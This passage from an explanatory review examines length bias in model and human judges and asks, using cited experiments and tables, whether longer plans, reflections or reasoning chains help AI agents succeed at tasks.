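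For plans, the padding test could make the length-controlled win rate fairer. The regression estimates $\gamma + \lambda$, the value of useful detail plus the appeal of length itself, whereas the padding test estimates $\lambda$ alone because the padding adds nothing useful. Suppose raters choose a plan with 200 tokens of padding over the original 55% of the time, so $\lambda$ is about 0.001. Subtracting only that effect from the tuned plans' 60% win rate leaves 55%, which still includes the value of their useful detail. This assumes that padding appeals to raters as much as the surplus text in the tuned plans does. As with the padded reviews, seeing both versions side by side could also weaken the effect, which would make the test underestimate $\lambda$.

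### Comparing texts of equal length

An evaluator can avoid estimating a weight by comparing only texts of similar length, but such pairs may be rare. Suppose the tuned plans are on average 200 tokens longer than the old ones, and the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. Then only about 2% of pairs differ by less than 20 tokens. Out of 1,000 comparisons that leaves 22, and the margin of error on the win rate is about 21 percentage points either way. Those pairs would also come from unusual tasks, where the tuned plans happened to be short or the old ones long.

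Hu and colleagues avoid the shortage by using reference answers of matching length, a method they call AdapAlpaca. For plans, a developer would have the old agent write versions at several lengths and use the one closest in length to the tuned agent's plan. But an agent told to write a longer plan may pad it, which would make the comparison easier for the tuned agent to win.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, matched output lengths across training methods. They varied the strength of three length controls and compared them at the settings where each made outputs about 30% shorter than training for quality alone did. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-4B.

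| Training | Average tokens | Average score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3,792 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| Quality reward only | 4,207 | 32.0 | 26.9 |
| Their method | 2,845 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| Two other length controls | 2,824 and 2,877 | 29.2 and 29.1 | 25.1 and 24.8 |

The method rewards brevity only among answers that score above average for quality. The trained model wrote 25% less than the starting model and still scored 12 points higher, so the gain did not depend on writing more. The other two controls lost about a quarter of the gain at the same length, which suggests that the choice of which text to cut matters a great deal.

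However, instruction following declined even though the average rose. The whole gain came from difficult dialogue and creative writing, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Biases of GPT-4.1 other than length bias could explain part of the gain, even at matched lengths.

### Measuring the effect for each judge and kind of text

Model judges can also be much harsher on long steps. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, had GPT-5-mini rate 594,690 steps from solutions to maths problems as sound or unsound, and compared its verdicts with human labels. (Their technical notes give the version as gpt-5.4-mini.)

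| Step length (characters) | Number of steps | Sound according to people | Sound according to GPT-5-mini | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50–100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100–200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200–500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |

GPT-5-mini also under-rated the 188 steps longer than 500 characters by about 30 points. The penalty seems to start abruptly at around 200 characters, so a regression with a constant weight per character would describe it badly.

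Length may not be the cause, though. Long steps tend to come late in a solution, and GPT-5-mini under-rated the steps in the last fifth of solutions by 32.2 points, whatever their length. Only 3% of steps exceed 200 characters, and if most of those come near the end, position could explain the whole gap. Separating the effects of length and position would require comparing long and short steps at the same position.

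Murugaboopathy and colleagues then described the rater's biases to it in plain words and asked it to rate a sample again. Its overall gap shrank from 7.8 points to 0.9, but on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The rater became less strict without getting much better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Similarly, a length-controlled win rate can correct the average result but cannot identify which long plans contain padding.

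The same rater's strictness also varied greatly with the material. It under-rated steps in science explanations by 5.8 points and the actions of web-browsing agents by 89.2 points, rejecting nearly all of those actions. A developer who had checked it only on maths or science would not have expected this.

Using a length weight from the wrong judge could distort scores just as much. In the padding test, about 306 extra words raised DeBERTa's log-odds of choosing the correct answer by 1.66 and lowered those of AllenAI's model by 1.21. Suppose a tuned agent's plans win 60% of comparisons and are 200 words longer. With those effects scaled to 200 words, the length-controlled win rate would be about 34% using DeBERTa's weight and 77% using AllenAI's. Developers therefore need to measure the effect of length for each judge, and separately for plans and reflections.

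## Agent runs: whether longer plans raise task success

Even a length-controlled win rate measures only a judge's preferences, so it cannot show whether longer plans help agents complete more tasks. Studies in which agents act on the plans find that a plan's judged quality predicts success poorly, and that putting a plan in an ordinary agent's prompt usually changes its success rate by only a few points in either direction. More planning seems to help on long tasks and with some weaker models, mostly when the software makes the agent follow the plan.

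### Judged quality and success

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, agents attempted AlfWorld's 134 household tasks with several kinds of plan. A model judge, Gemma-4-26B, scored each plan's quality from 0 to 3. It received the goal, the available tools and the plan, but no information about the run. No people scored the plans. The judge's instructions covered missing steps, unsuitable tools and unnecessary steps, so padding should have lowered a plan's score. The table shows the results for agents that used DeepSeek-V4.

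| Kind of plan | Average size | Judged quality | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential (revised after each step) | 4.1 steps | 2.84 | 64% |
| Predefined (fixed at the start) | 5.9 steps | 2.75 | 55% |
| Hierarchical (subgoals for separate workers) | 13.1 steps | 2.72 | 85% |
| Search (several rival plans) | 3.3 plans | 2.53 | 91% |
| Plan in an ordinary agent's prompt | 6.2 steps | 2.84 | 48% |

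Sequential plans tied for the highest score and search scored lowest, yet search succeeded far more often. Within each kind of plan, the correlation between a plan's score and its success ranged from −0.06 to 0.18 across the two models tested, so scores explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. In Planorama, people's preferences were similarly poor at predicting which plans helped them.

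The scale may partly explain the low correlations, because most plans scored close to the maximum of 3, leaving little variation in the scores. Search plans by Qwen3.6 had the lowest average score, 1.94, and the highest correlation.

Search also had an advantage unrelated to plan quality, because the agent tried each rival plan from a fresh start and a model judge then picked the trajectory it rated best. If each sequential attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent and the judge can pick the wrong one, but the jump from 64% to 91% is still only weak evidence that search produced better plans. Repetition does not explain the whole gain, though, since an ordinary agent without a plan improved only from 44% to 53% with three attempts and the same kind of judge.

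### How much of a long plan agents follow

An ordinary agent seldom carries out a long plan in full. On Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, DeepSeek-V4 carried out every step in order for 39% of plans with 4 or 5 steps, but for only 10% of those with 8 to 10. The agent need not treat long plans differently to produce this gap, because a longer plan has more steps at which it can deviate. If it follows any given step 81% of the time, it will complete about 39% of plans with 4.5 steps and 15% of plans with 9, close to the measured rates.

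Agents can also succeed without finishing the plan. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software issues that an agent must fix. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans for these issues had 13.7 parts on average, and the agent completed about two of them. Even so, it resolved 44% of the issues with hierarchical plans, compared with 40% with sequential plans, which had about four parts. Length may have had little to do with this difference, because each kind of plan used different software to run the agent.

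Adding a plan to an ordinary agent's prompt changed task success by between −2.4 and +4.4 percentage points across three models and four benchmarks. The plans averaged 4.6 to 7.6 steps.

### Supplied plans against no plan

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents plans written by GPT-5.4 mini. The 40 tasks included customer service for a shop and an airline, and office, travel and banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Three models, including GPT-5.4 mini, attempted each task three times with each of two plans and three times without a plan, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two plans for a task differed only in which piece of information the agent was supposed to look up first.

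Compared with no plan, the plans changed success rates by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points. Both extremes come from AgentDojo's 12 tasks, where one model had seven fewer successes out of 36 and another had three more. On the shop and airline tasks, the changes ranged from −6.7 to +5.1 points, and every 95% interval included or touched zero. The samples are too small to rule out a useful benefit or a real harm.

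On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 91,000 tokens per run without a plan and 134,000 or 139,000 with one, an increase of roughly half. Its success rate was 31% without a plan and 31% or 33% with one.

The plans did influence the agents. In a separate test on the shop tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up a particular record first 91% of the time when the plan put it first, 85% with no plan, and 0.3% when the plan put another record first. Someone who compared only the first two results would see a six-point difference and might conclude that plans hardly matter to this agent, a mistake Li and colleagues call the default trap. The trap also applies to shortening plans, since deleting a step changes little if the agent would have taken that step anyway.

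On the shop and airline tasks, a single sentence naming the priority generally influenced the agent's first lookup about as much as the full plan did. Generic guidance with no stated priority sometimes had an effect too, making GPT-5.4 mini 27 points more likely to look up one particular record first on the airline tasks. Text like Plan B's seven empty steps might therefore change what an agent does, though this test did not measure whether the agent then succeeded more often.

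### Long runs and hard tasks

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each trajectory from 0 to 10 for how much the agent relied on internal reasoning rather than feedback from the environment. Agents scored high if they kept planning without acting, issued several dependent actions at once, or quit without checking their work. The paper reports 4,018 trajectories in its abstract but 3,908 in its results section. Higher scores correlated with fewer resolved issues. Among models trained to reason at length, each extra point was associated with a resolution rate about eight percentage points lower.

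Ability could explain much of this, because smaller models had higher overthinking scores and are also worse at fixing software. The score also doesn't measure length. OpenAI's o1 reasons for longer at high effort than at low effort, but its average score was lower (2.4 against 2.8). It resolved 29.1% of issues at high effort for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort for $400.

A comparison within one model is more convincing. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice per issue at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, it resolved 27.3% of issues for $800. With three runs, it resolved 30.3% for about $1,200. These prices apparently exclude the cost of the judge. Because the compared runs used the same model on the same issue, neither model ability nor issue difficulty can explain the gain. However, the score may partly reflect failure itself, because the judge counts quitting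 early as overthinking.

Difficulty also distorts comparisons between long and short plans, because hard tasks need more steps and fail more often. Suppose an agent writes brief and detailed plans equally often for two kinds of task, with these invented results:

| Task | Brief plan | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rebooking a flight | 4 steps, 90% success | 8 steps, 90% success |
| Moving a company's data | 10 steps, 30% success | 20 steps, 50% success |

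Extra detail never lowered success, and it raised success on the data moves by 20 percentage points. But if the two tasks are equally common, long plans look harmful, because plans with up to 8 steps succeed 90% of the time and plans with 10 or more succeed 40% of the time.

The way around this is to compare several attempts at the same task. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 written chains of reasoning per question from each of ten models. They then subtracted the question's average from each chain's length and correctness:

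$$\tilde{\ell}_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \bar{\ell}_i, \qquad \tilde{y}_{ij} = y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the length of chain $j$ for question $i$, $y_{ij}$ is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the bars mark averages for the question. In the invented example, a detailed plan for a data move is 5 steps longer than average and 10 points more successful, so the correlation is positive. For the real chains it was negative, and with most models the shorter chains for a question were more often correct.

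In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition maths problems.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
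| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The largest gap between the shortest and longest chains is 34.5 points. For three of the four models, though, the shortest chain beat a random one by only two to five points, while the longest trailed the random one by 12 to 19. An unusually long chain therefore seems to be a stronger sign of failure than a short one is of success. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions still needed longer reasoning, so a fixed length limit could hurt results most on those questions.

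One method for saving time and tokens starts several answers in parallel and stops them all when the first one finishes its reasoning, so the amount of reasoning adapts to the question. With one model, this used up to 40% fewer reasoning tokens than a majority vote of the same accuracy. Taking a vote among the first three answers to finish was consistently more accurate than the ordinary majority vote, and up to 33% faster.

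Comparing attempts at the same question cannot show whether length causes errors, because a model that gets stuck also writes more. Feng and colleagues therefore measured the share of reasoning steps spent on abandoned approaches. This share predicted errors more consistently than length did. Removing the abandoned parts from reasoning chains that had led to wrong answers raised accuracy substantially, so failed attempts left in the text seem to mislead the model later.

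An opening plan is less prone to this problem than a whole trajectory, because trouble during the run cannot lengthen a plan the agent has already written. Reflections are more prone to it, because a messy failure gives the agent more to write about and may also be harder to fix. Long reflections could therefore precede failed retries without causing them.

### Varying how far ahead and how often agents plan

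Experiments can avoid these problems by controlling how an agent plans and testing each planning method on the same tasks. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared agents that plan one tool call at a time with agents that write the whole plan first and revise it only if a call fails. Four models answered questions that required lookups in databases or Wikipedia.

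Accuracy with a full plan was within 4 points of accuracy when planning one call at a time in 17 of 20 comparisons. In two of the others, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher with a full plan. When it planned one call at a time on those questions, it repeated an identical call in about a third of the tasks. In the remaining comparison, Qwen3 235B scored 10 points lower with a full plan.

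On one set of database questions, GPT-4.1 mini was equally accurate with and without a full plan, but used about 44,000 tokens per question with one and 120,000 without. It wrote more with the full plan, 346 tokens against 198, but this was under 1% of the total. Most of the tokens came from rereading the instructions and tool descriptions before every call. More planning text at the start can therefore reduce the total number of tokens a run uses.

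Otani and colleagues also checked whether planning one call at a time copes better with complicated questions. They measured each question's depth $d$, the longest chain of calls that depend on one another, and its breadth $b$, the total number of calls divided by the depth. Leaving out some control variables, their regression was

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_d d + \beta_b b + x\,(\beta_S + \beta_{dS}\, d + \beta_{bS}\, b)$$

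where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer and $x$ is 1 for planning one call at a time and 0 for a full plan. If planning one call at a time helped more on complicated questions, $\beta_{dS}$ and $\beta_{bS}$ would be positive. Of the 24 estimates, 17 were not significant, six were negative and one was positive. The questions were all well defined, however, and the researchers expect step-by-step planning to remain useful for open-ended exploration.

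In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent made a new plan. Their agents, based on Llama 3.3 70B, played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and searched for a target in a partly hidden network. They planned at every step, at fixed intervals or never. In both environments, the agents did best when they planned at intermediate frequencies. Those that planned at every step of the network search doubled back the most, perhaps because each new plan could undo the last. Frequent planning adds both text and changes of direction, so the experiment cannot show which lowered performance.

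The researchers then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to decide for itself when to plan. The training maximised the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t - k\,|p_t|\big)$$

where $R_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $|p_t|$ is the number of tokens in any plan written at that step, $k$ is a price per token and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. As when Bensal and colleagues rewarded reflections for a successful retry, no rater's taste enters the reward. Suppose a correct rebooking earns 1 and $k$ is 0.0001. Ignoring the discount, Plan A costs 0.02 and Plan B costs 0.04, so the longer plan pays for itself only if it raises the chance of a correct rebooking by more than two percentage points.

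Higher penalties for planning made the agent plan less often and more briefly, without much harm to its performance. The trained agent scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model (0.387 against 0.379) and generated 85% fewer tokens.

### Where more planning helps

The effect of planning is clearest on long tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, ordinary agents did much worse on the longer AlfWorld tasks, with or without a plan in the prompt. Agents whose software enforced a hierarchical or search plan declined much less. The differences were modest on short tasks. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found a similar pattern on questions that require following a chain of facts. As the chain grew longer, accuracy fell quickly for agents that chose whichever step looked best at the moment, and more slowly for those that looked ahead. Accuracy still fell quickly when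 agents kept several candidate paths open but judged each one by its next step.

Weaker models sometimes gain more from a detailed plan than stronger ones do. On SWE-bench Verified, moving from no plan to an enforced hierarchical plan raised task success from 13% to 29% for Gemma-4-26B and from 18% to 33% for Qwen3.6, but only from 38% to 44% for the stronger DeepSeek-V4. This pattern did not appear in the same comparison on WebArena, a set of website tasks.

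A weak model may also need to learn how to use plans. When Paglieri and colleagues trained their 8B model by trial and error alone, it did worse with planning than without. Planning helped when the model first learned from example runs that included plans. The fully trained agent could also follow plans written by people, and with those plans it collected diamonds in Crafter, which it had never done alone.

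More detail can also make a plan brittle. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), which compares plan formats for web agents, reports that agents sometimes failed because they had to search for exact words or sections when a looser approach would have worked. For example, a rebooking plan that tells the agent to click "Change flight" can fail on a website where the button is labelled "Manage booking". The instruction "open the cancelled booking" would still work there.
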